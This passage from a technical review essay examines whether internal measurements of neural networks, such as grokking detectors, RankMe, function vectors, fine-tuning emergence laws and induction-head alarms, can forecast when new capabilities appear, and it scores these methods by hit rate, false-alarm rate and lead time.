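Every measure is practical to compute for small models. Measuring the defect every 100 training steps adds about 20% to the number of forward and backward passes, and doing so every 500 steps adds about 4%. For the circuit-based measures, most of the work is the analysis that comes first. Nanda and colleagues describe theirs as requiring significant manual effort, even for a one-layer network that does a single task.

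Generic measures avoid that effort, but many of them don't distinguish networks that will generalise from those that won't. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tests this with detectors that need no test labels. In transformers, the token embeddings become more concentrated on a few Fourier frequencies before grokking in all 14 runs that grok, by about 7,600 steps, but this also happens in all 7 runs that never grok. A second detector, based on the singular values of a feed-forward matrix, also fires before grokking in all 14 runs and in all 7 that never grok. By the version of Bayes' rule given earlier for precursors, neither signal should change the estimate of whether a run will grok.

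The embedding detector uses partial knowledge of the circuit, since it assumes a Fourier solution. Knowing the general form of a solution evidently isn't enough to prevent false alarms.

The same paper tried 63 combinations of measure, time window and threshold on a simpler network without attention. Only one, based on gradient size, gave an early signal in every run with no false alarms. One success in so many attempts could easily be luck, and the paper calls this result exploratory.

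Other generic measures have similar problems:

- In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), an alarm based on the log-probability of correct answers went off in all four grokking runs of one test, but in only two of them before grokking began. Its false-positive rate was 50%, so an early alarm was no more common in runs that grokked than in runs that didn't.
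- The size of the weights tends to fall as a network generalises. *ILDR* (2026) notes that this usually happens at or after the transition. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the sum of squared weights starts to fall thousands of epochs earlier, so the timing seems to vary between set-ups.
- The share of weight movement that lies along a single direction begins to decline before grokking on Dyck and modular arithmetic. On SCAN it keeps rising through the transition, which leads Xu to conclude that it isn't a universal precursor.
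- *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) gives warnings at least 8,800 steps ahead in all ten of its runs, using a threshold on spectral entropy, a close relative of RankMe. But the threshold is 0.609 for modular arithmetic and 0.655 for combining permutations, so a new task might need its own calibration.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) likewise reports that its own label-free spectral indicator failed in a confirmation test.

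All of the grokking results come from small networks trained on small, artificial datasets. Xu's largest model has about 1.5 million parameters, and Xu lists billion-parameter language models as untested. Generic measures can in principle be applied to such models without modification, but a circuit-based measure requires someone to find the circuit first.

Character counting shows how that search can become easier. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, represents the number of characters in a line with curved structures, and confirmed their role through interventions. That description made it possible for *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) to look for the same structure in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, where it found that the average hidden states for different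 counts lie on a shape like a helix. Researchers could now look for this shape in the checkpoints of another language model. If it forms as it does in Chaudhari's small transformer, though, it would appear only as the model learns to break lines correctly.

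## Predicting which capability will appear, and when

A researcher who measures a small transformer's hidden states at step 1,000 could try to predict any of the following, from the vaguest to the most specific:

- Something will change: the model will acquire at least one more task before training ends.
- Which capability will appear: the model will acquire modulo but not multiplication.
- In what order: it will acquire addition before modulo.
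- At what step: it will acquire modulo at step 6,500, give or take 500.

Predicting only that something will change has little value, because something changes in almost every run. A developer scheduling safety tests needs to know which capability to test for, and preferably when it will appear.

### Scoring a warning

A warning needs a rule, such as a threshold on some internal measure, and the researcher has to fix that rule before looking at the runs that will test it. With enough measures and thresholds to choose from, some rule will fit any set of finished runs. Three numbers then describe how well the rule works:

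- The hit rate is the share of acquired capabilities for which the alarm went off beforehand.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of capabilities the model never acquires for which the alarm goes off anyway.
- The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and acquisition.

Billa's precursor rate is a hit rate, which by Bayes' rule is of little use for prediction without the false-alarm rate. Suppose a model trains on ten candidate tasks and acquires three. A signal that fires for all ten tasks has a hit rate of 100%, but only 30% of its alarms are correct. A signal that fires for four tasks, two of which the model acquires, has a hit rate of only 67%, but 50% of its alarms are correct.

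| The signal fires for | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 3 of 3 (100%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Four tasks | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The signal that flags all ten tasks catches every acquisition, but only 30% of its flags are correct, which is the precision that picking tasks at random would give on average. The more selective signal misses one acquisition, but it is the only one of the two that provides information about which tasks the model will acquire.

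False alarms matter even more when the model acquires few of the monitored capabilities. If a developer monitors 1,000 capabilities and the model acquires ten, a rule that detects all ten with a 5% false-alarm rate also raises about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six is correct.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint by Gunner Levi Howe, turns these requirements into a protocol. An alarm gets no credit if it comes after the event. The researcher chooses thresholds using only the training runs, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and needs at least five runs without the capability on each side of every split. That minimum is low, because although the 5% limit allows no false alarms in five runs, a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 45% would still pass about one time in twenty.

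Howe also separates runs that would acquire the capability with more training from runs that can't acquire it at all. If a run ended too early, an alarm on it isn't clearly false. This distinction matters for the two cases in Billa's experiment where a model didn't acquire a capability, both involving level 3 multiplication. The 151-million-parameter model might well have learned the task with more training, since the 85-million-parameter model learned it at step 43,000. Neither case is therefore a reliable test for false alarms.

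### Billa's tests of order

Billa tested whether early RankMe predicts the order in which a model acquires its tasks, using concordance, the share of task pairs whose order by RankMe at the collapse floor matches their order of acquisition. Guessing gives 50%. For pairs of one easy and one hard task, concordance is 93% in the revised version of the paper, up from 88% in the first. For two tasks of the same difficulty class, it is close to chance. Billa interprets this to mean that RankMe indicates whether a capability will appear, but not when it will appear relative to others. It is doubtful that RankMe indicates even whether a capability will appear, because the hidden states also collapse on tasks that a model never learns, such as logical deduction in the 410-million-parameter Pythia.

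The 93% is also less useful than it sounds, because the labels "easy" and "hard" come from typical acquisition times. Anyone who knows those times can order nearly all the mixed pairs without measuring anything, as Billa points out in the first version. Five easy and three hard tasks make 15 mixed pairs, so 93% amounts to about one mistake in 15. A single score for all pairs would hide the problem. With 14 of the 15 mixed pairs right and the other 13 at chance, the total would be 73%, which looks like a respectable forecast.

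In the first version, concordance within each class was 27% for easy tasks and 78% for hard ones. Ties may explain why the figure for easy tasks is below the 50% expected from guessing. That version's main table gives the same acquisition step for many easy tasks, including step 200 for all four in the largest model. Across the five models, 13 of the 30 easy pairs are tied. If ties count as wrong, the expected score from guessing falls to 28%.

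The 78% is harder to explain. Billa attributes it mainly to sort being clearly the easiest of the four hard tasks and multiplication clearly the hardest, but these two tasks have the highest average collapse floors, so RankMe doesn't place them at opposite ends. Ranking the hard tasks by average floor gives a concordance of 43% with the dates in the main table if a higher floor is taken to predict later acquisition, and 57% if it is taken to predict earlier acquisition. The floors of individual models vary around these averages, which may account for the difference from 78%. The revision moves sort to the easy class, and the apparent predictive skill within the hard class disappears.

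Billa also ran a "swap test" on pairs of tasks whose order differs between model sizes. These pairs are the hardest test, because a fixed ranking of the tasks can't be right at both sizes. In the first version, early RankMe predicted the direction of the swap only 26% of the time. That is no better than chance, but whether it is worse depends on the scoring. If RankMe has to give the right order at both sizes, random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. If it only has to shift in the right direction, chance is 50%, the level marked on Billa's chart.

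The training steps behind these swaps are uncertain, though. The main table in the first version is labeled level 2, but its steps for modulo and multiplication match those listed for level 3 in the appendix. In the main table, addition comes before modulo at the third model size but no longer does at the fourth. If level 2 steps are used for both tasks, that change happens between the two smallest models.

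The revised dates leave almost nothing to test, because only two of the nine same-level pairs among addition, modulo and multiplication ever change order across the six sizes. One is modulo and multiplication at level 2, whose dates are never more than 500 steps apart, well within the variation between seeds. The other is addition and modulo at level 3.

When capabilities appear in a stable order across model sizes, a small model's order can be used to forecast a larger model's. For these nine combinations of task and level, the order in the smallest model correctly predicts 25 of 27 pairs in the 151-million-parameter model, which has about 370 times more parameters. This count includes only pairs of different tasks and places level 3 multiplication last in both models. Most of the pairs are easy to predict, since a level 1 task usually comes before a level 3 task, but the prediction is also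 right for seven of the nine pairs at the same level. This baseline requires no internal measurement, so any geometric forecast of order should have to beat it.

### A shared order in language models

The same idea works to some extent for language models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the "Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis" that models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, with simple skills before the skills that combine them. They tested it on models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and LLM360 families.

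The test set has 91 tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 are composites that chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Liu and colleagues evaluated about 20 checkpoints per model and counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where exact-match accuracy passed 80%. Models learn early to copy and to answer simple questions about what a pronoun refers to. They then learn to change case, then to change word form, then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge, and finally to do a long tail of harder tasks and composites.

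The rank correlation between two models' orders averages 0.81 over 45 pairs. It ranges from 0.64, for the smallest Pythia and the largest OLMo-2, to 0.93, for several pairs of newer models. High agreement between models with different training data is notable, particularly for Amber, which was trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, which was trained with a focus on code.

Part of the agreement may reflect which tasks the models can learn at all, because tasks that a model never learns tie for last place in its order. If two models both failed the same 30 of the 91 tasks and learned the other 61 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.69.

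Results with relative thresholds are consistent with this concern. When Liu and colleagues dated each task to the point where the model reached half of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and with 80% of the best accuracy it fell to 0.50. The lowest correlation for any pair was 0.08. They argue that a relative threshold is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a very low maximum early on without being able to do the task. That is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold, but it also means that some of the consistency seen with a fixed threshold comes from differences in how well models can ever do each task.

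The evidence that components come before composites is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. It isn't clear what the 76 cases are, since there are 38 composite tasks. "No earlier" includes ties, which are common because there are only about 20 checkpoints. Some of the exceptions may come from shortcuts. In one composite task, the model must give the first letter of the Spanish translation of an English word. It can answer correctly for "hello" without translating, because "hola" also starts with "h".

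Developers could use a shared order to predict which skill a model will learn next. If earlier models learned to translate soon after they learned plurals, a new model that has just learned plurals may soon learn to translate. But the order comes from observing earlier models, so it can't include an ability that none of them acquired.

### Learning curves from function vectors

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a task's whole learning curve from the model's internal representation of the task, called a function vector. To compute this vector, they gave the model prompts with worked examples, kept only the prompts it answered correctly, and averaged the activations at the last token, where the answer begins. They used hidden states from a single layer for eight of the nine models in this test, and the outputs of a few attention heads for the largest OLMo-2.

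The prediction uses kernel ridge regression, which estimates an unknown value from known values of similar items. For a held-out composite task $c$, it works as follows:

1. Scale all the function vectors to length 1 and compute the similarity of each pair of tasks, $K(v_i, v_j) = \exp(-\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. It is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$.
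2. Put the similarities among the other tasks in a matrix $K_S$, and their similarities to the held-out task in a vector $k_c$.
3. Compute a weight for each of the other tasks, $w = (K_S + \lambda I)^{-1} k_c$. The small number $\lambda$ prevents extreme weights.
4. At each checkpoint $t$, predict the held-out task's accuracy as the weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies at that checkpoint, $\hat a_c(t) = w^{\top} y_t$.

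If two known tasks, A and B, have a similarity of 0.2, and the held-out task has a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.3 to B, then with $\lambda = 0$ the weights are 0.875 for A and 0.125 for B. The matrix inverse keeps B's weight low because A already accounts for part of B's similarity to the held-out task. At a checkpoint where the model scores 80% on A and 40% on B, the prediction is 75%.

The weights depend only on the vectors, so they stay the same for the whole run. The predicted curve is a fixed mixture of other tasks' curves, and predicting accuracy at step 50,000 requires the other tasks' accuracies at step 50,000. The method therefore fills in a missing curve from known ones and doesn't forecast later accuracy. Smoothing is another obstacle to forecasting, because Liu and colleagues smooth each curve with a Gaussian filter, which normally averages over later checkpoints as well as earlier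 ones.

The average $R^2$ over 26 held-out tasks ranges from 0.68 to 0.84 across the models. This $R^2$ is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve can score high if it has the right shape but the wrong height. For example, a prediction of exactly half the true accuracy at every checkpoint would score 1. Any two rising curves also correlate to some degree. The average error in predicted accuracy is more informative and ranges from 7 to 20 percentage points.

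The choice of known tasks illustrates the difference between the two scores. Liu and colleagues repeated the prediction using only simple tasks:

| Model | $R^2$, all other tasks | $R^2$, simple tasks only | Error, all other tasks | Error, simple tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.68 | 0.72 | 20 points | 30 points |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.72 | 0.60 | 7 points | 29 points |
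| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7 points | 21 points |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 0.84 | 0.86 | 10 points | 24 points |

In the smallest Pythia and the largest OLMo-2, $R^2$ rises slightly without the composites, but the error grows by 10 and 14 points, respectively. Liu and colleagues interpret the larger errors as a sign that composites share structure their components lack. Having closely related composites among the known tasks probably helps too. For example, one of the best predictions is for translating a French word into English capitals, with an error of under 2 points in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, and the known tasks include the same translation in lower case.

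The description of the method does not say which checkpoint the function vectors come from. They could come from the end of training or from each checkpoint in turn, but neither version can forecast an ability before the model shows any sign of it. In the first, the prediction uses a model that has already learned the task. In the second, a task the model always gets wrong has no vector, because the vectors are computed from correctly answered prompts.

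The held-out tasks also include hardly any that the models fail to learn, so the method has almost no opportunity to raise a false alarm. Liu and colleagues discard tasks whose accuracy barely changes during training. In practice, these were composites that involve reversing a word, on which accuracy usually stayed at zero. Twelve of the 38 composites involve reversal, and removing them leaves the 26 in the test.

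A real forecast would use only function vectors and accuracies from before a chosen checkpoint to predict the later accuracy curves. For tasks the model has not yet answered correctly, the vectors could be computed from all prompts instead of only those with correct answers. Function vectors would work as a warning if similarity to learned tasks still identified which tasks the model would learn next, and tasks it never learned lacked that similarity.

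### Forecasting by fine-tuning

An older method, from *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), tries to predict when stronger models will succeed at a task by using weaker models that still score at chance. It briefly fine-tunes the weaker models on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, so the ability appears in weaker models than it does with prompting alone. More fine-tuning data makes this shift larger.

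They describe accuracy as flat down to a certain pretraining loss $E$ and rising in a straight line below it:

$$\text{accuracy} = A \max(E - L, 0) + B$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, $B$ the accuracy at chance and $A$ the slope. The point of emergence $E$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$ through an "emergence law":

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted to fine-tuned models, and the law is then extrapolated by reducing $D$, the number of examples, to the handful in an ordinary prompt. With made-up values of $k = 0.05$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.75$ and a natural logarithm, the ability emerges at a loss of 2.10 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples and 1.98 with 100. For a prompt with five examples, the law predicts emergence at a loss of 1.83, and this prediction can be made even if no existing model has a loss that low.

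Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted it only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the larger models to find the true point of emergence. The prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true loss on all four benchmarks. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the prediction would still work.

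| Benchmark | What it tests | Compute ahead of emergence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The tolerance of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate test on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to succeed about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, or about 4.6 times the size of the existing model. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in size. Nobody could check the forecast, because no Llama 2 model of that size exists.

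The method gives clear advance warning, and its rule doesn't depend on the larger models' results. Its false-alarm rate is unknown because performance on all four benchmarks was already known to emerge in the larger models. Testing the law on a benchmark where these models never rise above chance would show whether it sometimes predicts emergence that doesn't occur.

Fine-tuning and probing both use labelled examples to look for an ability that the model doesn't show by itself. A probe leaves the model unchanged and can find only what is linearly readable, while fine-tuning changes the weights and may create part of the ability it is meant to detect. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* repeats this question and lists the fourfold range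 as a limitation.

Other forecasts extrapolate from benchmark scores without retraining. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reviews several of them. In one, Owen used training compute to predict results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and could forecast the overall score but not the scores on individual tasks. In another, a single factor explained most of the differences between models across benchmarks. Such a factor helps predict that a larger model will be better, but not which ability it will gain.

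### Forecasting the step

Models with the same size, data and settings can acquire an ability at different times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten random seeds at each of several Pythia sizes. One task is to continue a series of numbers already shown once in the prompt. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million can do this by the end of training, but at smaller sizes, some seeds never learn it. Larger models acquire capabilities earlier on average, but the training step varies from seed to seed. Each acquisition step is measured on a single prompt, so some of this variation may be specific to that prompt.

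A forecast based only on model size, data and task predicts that an ability will appear at the same step in every model that shares them. Predicting differences between those models requires a measurement from each training run. Howe tested this by training 30 two-layer transformers, which differed only in their random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Induction, the ability to continue a passage from its earlier occurrence, appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

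The internal signal is based on the known structure of the circuit. As in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, heads that attend to the previous token form first, and the heads that continue repeated text build on them. Howe issues the warning when a score for attention to the previous token reaches 0.10 in the first layer.

| Signal | Rank correlation with the step of acquisition | Median lead |
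|---|---|---|
| Attention to the previous token | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Best threshold on training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Both signals rank the 30 runs equally well, but the loss crosses its threshold when the ability is already appearing, so a rank correlation alone would wrongly suggest that the loss predicts the ability in advance. The size of the gradual improvement in copying before the ability appeared did not correlate with when it appeared (−0.03).

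From the first 15 runs, Howe derived a rule that induction will appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. If the alarm comes at step 5,500, the rule predicts induction between steps 6,325 and 6,625. The interval is about a sixth as wide as the full range of dates, and induction appeared within it in all 15 remaining runs. The same rule, unchanged, also held for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs on a new artificial language. This is much closer to a usable warning than anything in Billa's experiment, because it predicts a separate date for each run.

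Howe also tested for false alarms by training ten models on the same language without any repetition, so they couldn't learn induction. The alarm never went off in these models. But when a new language made attention to the previous token useful for predicting ordinary text, the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn induction, because the component had formed for that purpose instead.

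Requiring a second signal, an early improvement in copying at the same checkpoint, removed all ten false alarms. In the runs on this language that did learn induction, the combined rule gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. Ten runs is a small sample, and zero false alarms in ten is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level. The whole project has 33 runs in which the capability can't form, and zero false alarms across all of them would lower that limit to about 9%.

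The fixed delay didn't hold under every change in the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and induction 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a proportion. In 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to acquisition, so the forecast is 1.19 times the alarm step. This rule passed a new test in all five runs, but with a wider margin, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,500, the interval is 6,105 to 7,480, more than four times as wide as before.

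In the project's grokking experiments, a forecaster with several inputs gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new runs of the same kind. The warning disappeared when an intervention held the size of the weights in a range where normal runs never generalise. The intervention disrupted the same inputs that had suppressed false alarms. An alarm calibrated on one training recipe may therefore stop working when a developer changes the recipe, which developers often do.

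In public language models, Howe found the same order of events across seven sets of checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo. After 1 billion training tokens, OLMo-2 attends to previous tokens but can't yet continue repeated sequences. All five Pythia models tested acquire this second ability at the same checkpoint, so they can't show whether the signal predicts differences between runs. The Pythia models trained with several seeds, used in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, would allow that test on abilities that appear later, where the timing differs between seeds by more than the gap between two checkpoints.

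### Use in real training runs

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research into how networks work internally, treats forecasting as a goal for the field. It says a better understanding of training could help predict when certain capabilities will appear, and describes linking small mechanisms to large-scale changes in the loss landscape as a long-term hope. The studies discussed so far are all research experiments, and none involves a developer relying on an internal signal to forecast a capability while training a commercial model.

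Snell and colleagues compare their results with a forecast by OpenAI, which used the performance of models trained with 1,000 times less compute to predict results on some tasks. That is a far longer range than the fourfold lead from fine-tuning, but those models could already do the tasks to some extent, so there was a trend to extrapolate. An internal signal would be most valuable for abilities still at chance level, where there is no such trend.

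Liu and colleagues suggest a more modest use: running their simple tasks on each checkpoint to check whether a model is ahead of or behind the usual order. These are ordinary behavioural tests with short answers, so repeating them takes little compute. Internal signals are more useful for abilities that take a lot of time and compute to test, such as long tasks carried out by agents. A developer could use an alarm from these signals to decide when to run the full test, and a false alarm would lead to one unnecessary evaluation. A missed alarm would be more serious, since the developer might not run the test until well after the model had acquired the ability.
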